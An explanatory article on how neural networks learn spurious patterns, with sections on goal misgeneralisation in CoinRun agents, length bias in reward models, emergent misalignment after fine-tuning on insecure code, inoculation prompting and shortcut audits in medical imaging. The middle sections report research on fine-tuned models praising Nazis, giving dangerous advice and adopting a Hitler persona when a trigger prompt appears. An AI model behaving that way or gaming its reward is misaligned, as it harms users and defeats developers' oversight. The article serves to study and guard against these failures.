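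A related experiment compared two networks trained on the same 200 simulated image sequences of a swinging pendulum. One repeatedly predicted the next image's features. The other estimated the pendulum's starting state, then calculated its later states using equations of motion that contained a learned energy function. Over 400 steps, the typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians for the first network and 0.22 for the second. The second also received information about acceleration during training, so its equations were not its only advantage.

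These replies show that the failure was not inevitable, and that how a network receives its data and which tasks it trains on can matter more than the number of examples. None of them shows that ordinary training on more orbits would have produced Newton's law. Vafa's team also gave five simulated orbits to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them to fill in missing force values, with mostly poor results. But the team did not tell the models that the values were forces, the test was small, and newer models have replaced all three.

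### Sentence patterns in language models

Language data also contain patterns that come from how people produced them. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall that models could often answer correctly on popular datasets after reading only one of the sentences. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed that a model given only the second sentence could get about 67% of one dataset right, when guessing would get about a third. The people who wrote the sentences had often used words such as "nobody" to create contradictions. The dataset had about 570,000 sentence pairs, but its size did not remove the pattern because people wrote them all in the same way.

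*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines a less obvious pattern, the order of parts of speech in a sentence. If questions about geography usually have one grammatical form, a model might learn to associate that form with geography and give too little weight to the words. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same grammatical form.

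To test this, the researchers took OLMo-2 language models of three sizes, already trained on trillions of tokens, and trained them further on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The researchers then tested the models on the same facts, both in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject area. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the usual pattern first.

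| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |

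When the wording stayed close to that of the training sentences, changing the pattern lowered accuracy by 37 to 54 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently less affected. Replacing words with their opposites while keeping the pattern barely changed accuracy. Using random words lowered it a lot, so the question about a clouded Paris is not typical.

The design may exaggerate how unreasonable this behaviour was. To avoid giving away the subject, the team worded all the statements neutrally, saying only that one thing was associated with another. A model that knew both a person's occupation and birthplace could not tell from such a sentence which one to give, so it made sense to follow the pattern, which was the best available clue. The experiment shows that models with a great deal of earlier training quickly learn to use a sentence pattern, but not how often this causes errors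 in ordinary use.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on prompts from a public collection of training tasks. When judging the mood of tweets with synonym prompts, OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights had an accuracy of 85% on familiar patterns and 48% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%. However, the team counted a pattern as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A prompt that failed with the original wording is likely to fail again when a few words change, so any model that is sensitive to wording would show some drop. The team called the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the collection. They did not test reasoning models.

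### Tasks designed to be new

The ARC-AGI benchmarks provide some of the best evidence that recent models can handle unfamiliar tasks. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments without instructions, where the solver must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reports that humans can solve all of these environments.

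*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March. According to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

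The test environments are not public, so these results are hard to explain if networks can only repeat what they saw in training. The results also make it risky to assume that current models share the weaknesses of the ones that Vafa's and Shaib's teams tested. But we can't tell whether more training data caused the improvement, because developers also changed their models and training methods over those months. The two September scores also show how much the surrounding software matters.

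ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can discover a rule it hasn't been given, which is different from testing whether it relies on a misleading cue. A classifier that relies on grass already has a rule that worked throughout its training, so training does little to make it learn another. A model could be very good at discovering rules in a new game and still respond to an irrelevant sentence pattern in a familiar task.

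### Why undisclosed training data matter

A high score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden environments does not show whether a model has a general ability to explore and form hypotheses or was trained on thousands of similar games. Keeping the environments secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but their general format has been public since the benchmark's release, so they may still closely resemble the model's training data.

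Because LAION is public, Mayilvahanan's team could remove its drawings and train again, which showed how much of the success with artwork depended on having seen artwork. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial models, whose developers do not publish the full training data, and retraining would be far too expensive. The same lack of information also weakens claims of failure, such as Shaib's results for GPT-4o.

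The distinction between wide coverage and general ability may not matter to someone who uses a model only for tasks like those in its training data. A model that succeeded because of wide coverage will keep succeeding on those tasks. The distinction matters when conditions change, because a general ability might extend to cases outside the training data, while wide coverage gives no assurance about them.

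### Which patterns does more data remove?

More independent examples shrink chance correlations, as the formulas for small samples showed. For patterns that come from how the data were collected, the effect of adding examples depends on whether the data contain exceptions to those patterns.

Imagine a version of Waterbirds with 100 times as many pictures, collected in the same way. It would have 24,000 exceptions instead of 240, which is more for a network to memorise and gives it more material for learning about birds. But the background would still be right 95% of the time, so it would be as useful a clue as before. Suppose the network can recognise the bird itself with 90% accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to the background. The best way to combine the two clues is to add their log odds:

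background: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94
bird: ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20

When the bird and the background disagree, the network follows the background, and unlimited data wouldn't change that unless it improved bird recognition. If the extra pictures raised the accuracy of bird recognition to 99%, its log odds would be about 4.60, enough to outweigh the background. So more data of the same kind can reduce reliance on a cue that sometimes fails, but only if it makes the network better at using the reliable one. Even then, the background would influence the network's confidence.

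If the pattern has no exceptions, more data from the same source won't remove it, as with the blood test in the first section. A different source can contain exceptions, which is probably the main reason training on much of the internet helps. For example, one collection of photographs may show cows only on grass, while another includes cows on beaches. But combining sources doesn't remove a pattern they all share. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together in every modern record of the climate, so Clark's team had to simulate an atmosphere in which they did not.

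## Can limited training data teach a network the wrong goal?

Some networks, called agents, choose actions instead of making predictions. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, a rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training changes the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. An agent's goal here means the reward that its behaviour would maximise, whether or not the agent wants anything. If pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward throughout training, the rewards give no information about which one the agent should learn.

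### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The character starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

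The team calls this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where an agent gets stuck or runs into enemies because its skills fail in new conditions. The reward rule correctly rewarded only the coin, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

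"Go right" and "go to the wall" also earned the same reward in training. To tell them apart, Langosco's team let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin from the same levels. It gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

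Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident about 55% of the time, as in the replication, it would miss the coin in about 0.9% of all training levels. That small loss of reward was apparently enough for training to favour going after the coin. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere.

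Other tasks needed more varied training data. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### Reward models and long answers

It is easy to write a rule that rewards a coin, but nobody knows how to write one that rewards helpful answers. Developers of language models therefore often train a second network, called a reward model, on human comparisons. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

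P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with higher scores. If the reward model relies on a spurious pattern, this second stage trains the language model to produce more of it.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines one such pattern, answer length, in three datasets of comparisons between answers. Human judges chose the better answers in WebGPT, and upvotes on a technical forum determined them in Stack. In RLCD, a language model generated both the better and the worse answers.

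| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins against the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference for longer answers was weakest in the WebGPT data, but the reward model trained on that data relied on length the most. So the imbalance in the data does not fully explain the bias. For most pairs, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores even after training. When the scores differed greatly, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in pairs where the model preferred the wrong answer. Length seems to have been easy to learn from a minority of the pairs, while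 whatever else made an answer better was hard to learn. This resembles the simplicity bias of image classifiers.

To measure how much of the gain in score came from length, the team grouped answers from before and after reinforcement learning by length. Suppose short answers score 0 on average and long ones 1, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. If scores at each length also rise by 0.05, the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.85. Only 0.05 of this 0.65 gain, about 8%, comes from higher scores among answers of the same length.

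The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because training increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens, leaving few old and new answers of similar length to compare. With a training setting that kept the model closer to its original behaviour, the share not explained by length was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

The team also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Language models acting as judges rated the results about as highly as those from the learned reward. Any bias the judges have toward long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, training with the length rule produced answers that averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model raised the average to 141 tokens, but these answers won only 48% of comparisons with the original model's ordinary answers. Training on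 length must therefore have changed something else about the answers too.

Removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. It eliminated the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the reward model then predicted only 52.6% of choices correctly, barely better than guessing. On Stack, it led to shorter answers that the judges preferred. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

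Newer reward models still have a length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.47, even in models trained to avoid this bias. These figures are not directly comparable with the correlations in the table, which measure something slightly different. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others, because reward models rely on several related cues. It also cites work in which answers grew longer when a checklist replaced the learned reward, because 90.2% of the checklist's weight was on things an answer should include.

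But length is only partly a spurious cue. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often do prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. A reward model whose scores don't correlate with length at all might therefore also be wrong. The problem is a reward model that gives an answer a higher score for extra words that add nothing.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

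A small set of examples can also affect a language model's behaviour on topics that don't appear in the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the already trained model further, on about 6,000 coding requests and answers. The answers contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment.

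The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how widespread the behaviour was. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 65% when the eight questions included cues from the coding task.

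Two control datasets helped to identify the cause. The first paired the same requests with secure code. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. The second kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests either, so the effect must depend on the context of the code as well as the code itself. When a user asks for the flaw, the code suggests an author who is following instructions rather than one who is malicious or careless.

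Dubiński and colleagues later found an exception. GPT-4.1 trained on the legitimate-purpose version behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions used educational wording similar to that in the training data. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time. Models trained on secure code had rates near zero with either wording, so the educational wording alone did not cause the behaviour.

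Other kinds of data can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some misalignment even by training on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

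The insecure-code result does not hold for every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12, though this is less surprising because some of the test questions were also about safety and harm.

### Why does the change spread?

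One explanation is that the model learned to represent many kinds of people and characters during its earlier training on text. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the model's tendency to answer like someone who would write such code, and such a person might also give other harmful answers.

Experiments on the models' internal values support this. Wang and colleagues broke these values down into features, each a direction in the space of possible values, and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. Strengthening one of these, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

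*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) went further by intervening during fine-tuning. It identified a small set of directions that four unrelated subjects shared before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's internal values throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. The removal result shows that the directions were necessary for fine-tuning to produce the effect, while the addition result shows only that they can produce it.

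Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to such features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The effect apparently depends on whether the villainous text appears as the model's own answer to a user.

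*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, in which the models that behaved best at the start worsened more than the others. But Wang's team found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had received no safety training. Erosion also does not easily explain why the same insecure code did much less harm when users had asked for it.

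Schreiber and Goldstein blame excessive training. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused misalignment, they could stop early enough to avoid a significant effect while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the model would have gained. They could never do this for general misalignment when training on medical advice. A small effect could also remain where they found no significant one. Their result mainly concerns when misalignment appears, so it is compatible with the persona explanation.

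The persona explanation seems the best supported of the three, but it doesn't yet predict which models a dataset will affect. A model's earlier training seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal values before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding.

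### Changing what the same examples teach

Inoculation prompting uses the idea behind the legitimate-purpose control. Developers keep the training answers but add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals often but still answered in English.

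The Waterbirds calculation suggests why this works. A training answer has little effect on the weights if the model already gives it a high probability. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 99%. The push towards Spanish then falls by about 99%, while the push towards capitals stays about the same. Training should do little to make the model more likely to speak Spanish in general, because the instruction already makes it likely to answer in Spanish.

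The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from datasets of insecure code, unusual tastes and cheating on tasks. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. A prompt that described writing code but did not mention errors had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

The method does not always fully separate wanted traits from unwanted ones. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also made the model learn to write in capitals less well. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a second team kept most of a wanted playful style while removing almost all of an unwanted brevity, but with other combinations of traits the correction was sometimes too strong or too weak.

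A more serious limit is that the unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 examples whose answers matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, a model trained on this mix gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as the 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the behaviour. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only wording very similar to it brought the behaviour back.

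*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the unwanted behaviour more strongly if it produces internal values in the network closer to those produced by the training instruction. The similarity of these values predicted a prompt's effect better than the similarity between the prompt's text and the instruction's. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried a related method that marks the unwanted behaviour with an invented word. Prompts containing the word increased misalignment, often even when they negated the word.

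Two changes to the training data reduced the problem in Dubiński's experiments. When GPT-4.1 learned from deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, the training instruction led it to give misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These differences may help explain why Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90% during reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers and reasoning. Tan's and Dubiński's teams tested only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers.

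### How similar is this to relying on a background?

The coin next to the wall is much like a bird that always appears over water. In both cases, two features occur together in the training data, so the data don't determine which one the network will learn to use. Adding a few examples where one feature appears without the other can help.

Language models can also use context as an image classifier uses a background. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for answers in a code template. The template had appeared only with the insecure code, so it became a cue for the bad behaviour. The ordinary conversations taught the model to behave well without that cue.

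Wang's team found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove misalignment after training on insecure code. But Dubiński's team used up to 10,000 such examples and still found some misaligned answers with the code template, though only 0.41% of the time.

The insecure-code model differs from the image classifiers in where its new behaviour came from. A classifier that relies on water applies a rule that worked on its training pictures. The insecure-code examples contained no praise of Nazis and no medical advice, and 6,000 short programs could hardly have taught a model about either. The model had learned about both earlier, and fine-tuning made it more likely to use that knowledge harmfully.

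Wang and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a reward for incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though the reward for each answer was a single number, which carries far less information than a full example. They suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

Earlier training can matter for image classifiers too, as it did for the Waterbirds networks, but both possible cues were visible in those pictures, so a person could have listed them in advance. The same 6,000 programs can affect a large language model very differently depending on what it learned before, and a person could not tell from reading the programs which traits they will strengthen.

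## How can reliance on a spurious pattern be found before a network is used?

Reading the training data rarely shows which patterns a network has learned, so developers have to test the trained network. The usual test set comes from the same collection as the training data and contains the same misleading patterns. Medical imaging has some of the best-documented cases of networks that passed this kind of test by relying on those patterns.

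### High scores for the wrong reasons

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both systems and on 3,807 from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

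A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart, because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no other information, gave an AUC of 0.861.

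Within a single hospital, where this rule is useless, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It therefore seems to have ranked patients about as well in Indiana as in the hospitals it was trained on. The AUC of 0.931 was an overestimate of its ability even at those hospitals.

Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. The metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. To test whether networks use the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech's team made five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

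| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better on new X-rays from the same hospitals and seemed to do worse on X-rays from Indiana. But only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each figure for Indiana is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction.

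DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021). They trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 without it came from NIH, so an X-ray's source always revealed its label. The networks had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Other networks were trained on the Valencia X-rays, where the images with and without COVID-19 seemed better matched, but their AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on the first collection.

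Besides the lungs, these networks used left and right markers, arrows, the borders of the image and the position of the shoulders. The team considered whether the gap arose instead because the published X-rays showed more obvious disease. But the gap remained when they counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler networks had the same gap. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models and found that changing the data mattered much more than changing the architecture.

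More recent tools may have similar problems. In 2026, Dawood and colleagues examined networks that predict a tumour's biomarkers, such as genetic changes, from microscope images. The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts* reports that many of these networks relied on correlations between biomarkers or on obvious features of the tissue.

### Accuracy by subgroup

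The easiest test is to calculate accuracy separately for each group of cases, as Sagawa's team did for the four groups of bird pictures. It requires only a group label for each test case. According to Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?*, Dawood's team did this with more than 8,000 tumour samples, and performance often fell within groups of patients who shared another biomarker or tumour characteristic.

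Suppose 80% of tumours with a certain mutation are fast-growing, but only 20% of those without it are. A network that recognises only fast growth would have an AUC of 0.8 for the mutation, but among fast-growing tumours alone it could do no better than guessing. A lower AUC within subgroups can therefore be a sign that a network relies on a spurious pattern. It isn't proof, because some groups of patients are harder to diagnose for other reasons.

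The main limit is the number of cases. If a network gets 16 of 20 cases right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but its true accuracy could be much higher or lower. A standard 95% interval for a measured accuracy p on n independent cases, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives an interval of about 58% to 92% for 16 out of 20, and about 74% to 85% for 160 out of 200. Several images of one patient provide less information than the same number of independent cases, so the real interval may be wider.

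Testing many small subgroups also produces false alarms. A network whose true accuracy is 90% on every subgroup will still get 16 or fewer of 20 examples right about 13% of the time. Among 20 subgroups of this size, we would expect two or three to score this low by chance.

The cases that would expose a shortcut are often the rarest, because a strong shortcut has few exceptions. DeGrave's first collection had no such cases. Every X-ray from the published sources was positive for COVID-19, so dividing the collection into subgroups could not have separated the disease from the source.

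### Holding out whole hospitals, years or regions

If data come from several sources, such as hospitals, developers can leave one source out of training and test the network on it. A random split puts data from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so recognising the hospital helps the network on the test set too. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* reports that networks could easily identify which institution had submitted a microscope image and used this to predict patients' outcomes.

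The same approach works for time and place. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two groups of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 for the original group, whose X-rays ended in February 2021, and 0.67 for one whose X-rays continued until January 2022. The two periods overlapped, so time is only one possible reason for the difference. For weather networks, it makes sense to leave whole years or regions out of training, since neighbouring days and places have similar weather.

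Testing a network on more cases from one held-out hospital measures its performance there more precisely, but showing how it would do in other hospitals requires testing it in more of them. Even a network that fails in 45% of all hospitals would pass in five chosen at random about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so five passes are weak evidence that a network works nearly everywhere.

A shortcut that works in every hospital will also pass this test. DeGrave's team found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, even at new hospitals. Either could help a network predict COVID-19 without detecting any sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues mention a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well in every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis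 most.

Limiting a network to one hospital does not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech's team noticed the visible differences between the images only after looking through them by hand.

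### Changing one suspected cue

A more direct test is to change one cue, keep everything else the same and see whether the prediction changes. The tester has to suspect the cue first and be able to change it separately. Clark's climate test with fixed carbon dioxide was an example.

DeGrave's team swapped the left and right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without it. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the image without the disease and divided them by nearly 280 for the image with it. Because any pasted patch might disturb a network, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few changed the output as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image without COVID-19 raised its predicted odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks used the cues but not how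 often the cues decided a diagnosis.

A generative network can alter images in ways that are too complicated to do by hand. DeGrave's team trained one to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays that resembled those with it, and the reverse. It changed the lungs in a medically sensible way, but it also changed the markers and image borders. The original classifiers usually switched their predictions when given the altered images. Nobody has to name the cue in advance for this test, but a person still has to look at the altered images and recognise which changes are irrelevant.

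*RoentMod* (2026) describes a generative network that adds signs of one disease to a normal X-ray. When its developers tested existing X-ray networks on the edited images, the predicted probability of other diseases also rose. The networks may have learned a shortcut from diseases that often occur together. But the probabilities might also rise because some diseases look alike, or because a generator trained on real X-rays can add signs of a second disease by mistake.

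Researchers can also check a dataset for spurious cues before they train a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks called shortcut detectives, each of which responds to a single property of a picture, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate patients with COVID-19 from the others, its property is a possible shortcut. By this test, sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test can't rule out shortcuts based on properties for which no detective has been built.

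When nobody suspects a particular cue, researchers can try a standard set of changes. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images and in ordinary images of the same tissue after staining. Test accuracy was 76.4% for infrared and 83.9% for stained tissue. Without the comparison, the infrared result might have seemed acceptable. When the team converted the infrared images into artificial stained ones, accuracy rose to 83.2%, so the infrared images must have contained useful information that the network trained on them had not used.

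The team then distorted colour, texture and shape separately and measured how much the predictions changed. For the infrared network, 79% of the total response was to colour, which here means the mix of infrared wavelengths. They also trained new networks on images reduced to a single average colour. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5 percentage points for infrared images and by more than 20 for images of stained tissue. Colour is a genuine clue to cancer, so this is not a clear case of a spurious pattern, but it shows that a network can be reasonably accurate while using little of the information in an image.

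### Comparing networks with different seeds

Developers who can run training several times can compare how networks that differ only in their random seed handle new cases. They don't need the correct answers for those cases, because disagreement between the networks is itself a warning.

Comparing networks trained with different seeds detects behavior that the training data leave undetermined, as in D'Amour's experiments, but not a shortcut that every network learns. In DeGrave's first collection, the source of each example always indicated the correct answer, and networks with different seeds could all have learned to use it. DeGrave told Physics World that random variation in training still matters for audits, because one published method can produce different models. An audit of one trained model may therefore not apply to the one that a hospital installs.

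### Tracing predictions back to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how a prediction would change if a particular example were left out of the training set. It requires the training data and the network's weights. Removing each example in turn and retraining would give the exact answer but take far too long, so researchers use approximations.

The pavement model from the first section shows how one of them, influence functions, works. Its weight was 2.6, fitted to two examples: 1 hour of sunshine with 3 degrees of warming, and 2 hours with 5 degrees. The approximate change in the weight after removing an example is

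Δw ≈ (slope of that example's loss) / (curvature of the total loss)

For the first example, the slope is 2(2.6 − 3)(1) = −0.8. The curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the total loss changes with the weight, is 2(1² + 2²) = 10. The estimated weight is therefore 2.52, and retraining gives 2.5. For the second example, the estimate is much worse, 2.68 instead of 3. The formula assumes the curvature stays the same, but the second example accounts for 80% of it. In a large dataset, each example normally accounts for only a small part of the curvature.

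Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted this method to modern machine learning in 2017. In one test, they used a simple linear model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 young children. Koh and Liang removed 20 children who had not returned, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made many mistakes on children. For one of these mistakes, the method showed that each of the four remaining children had at least 30 times as much influence as any other patient. The model's coefficients had not revealed the problem, since 14 of its 127 inputs had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

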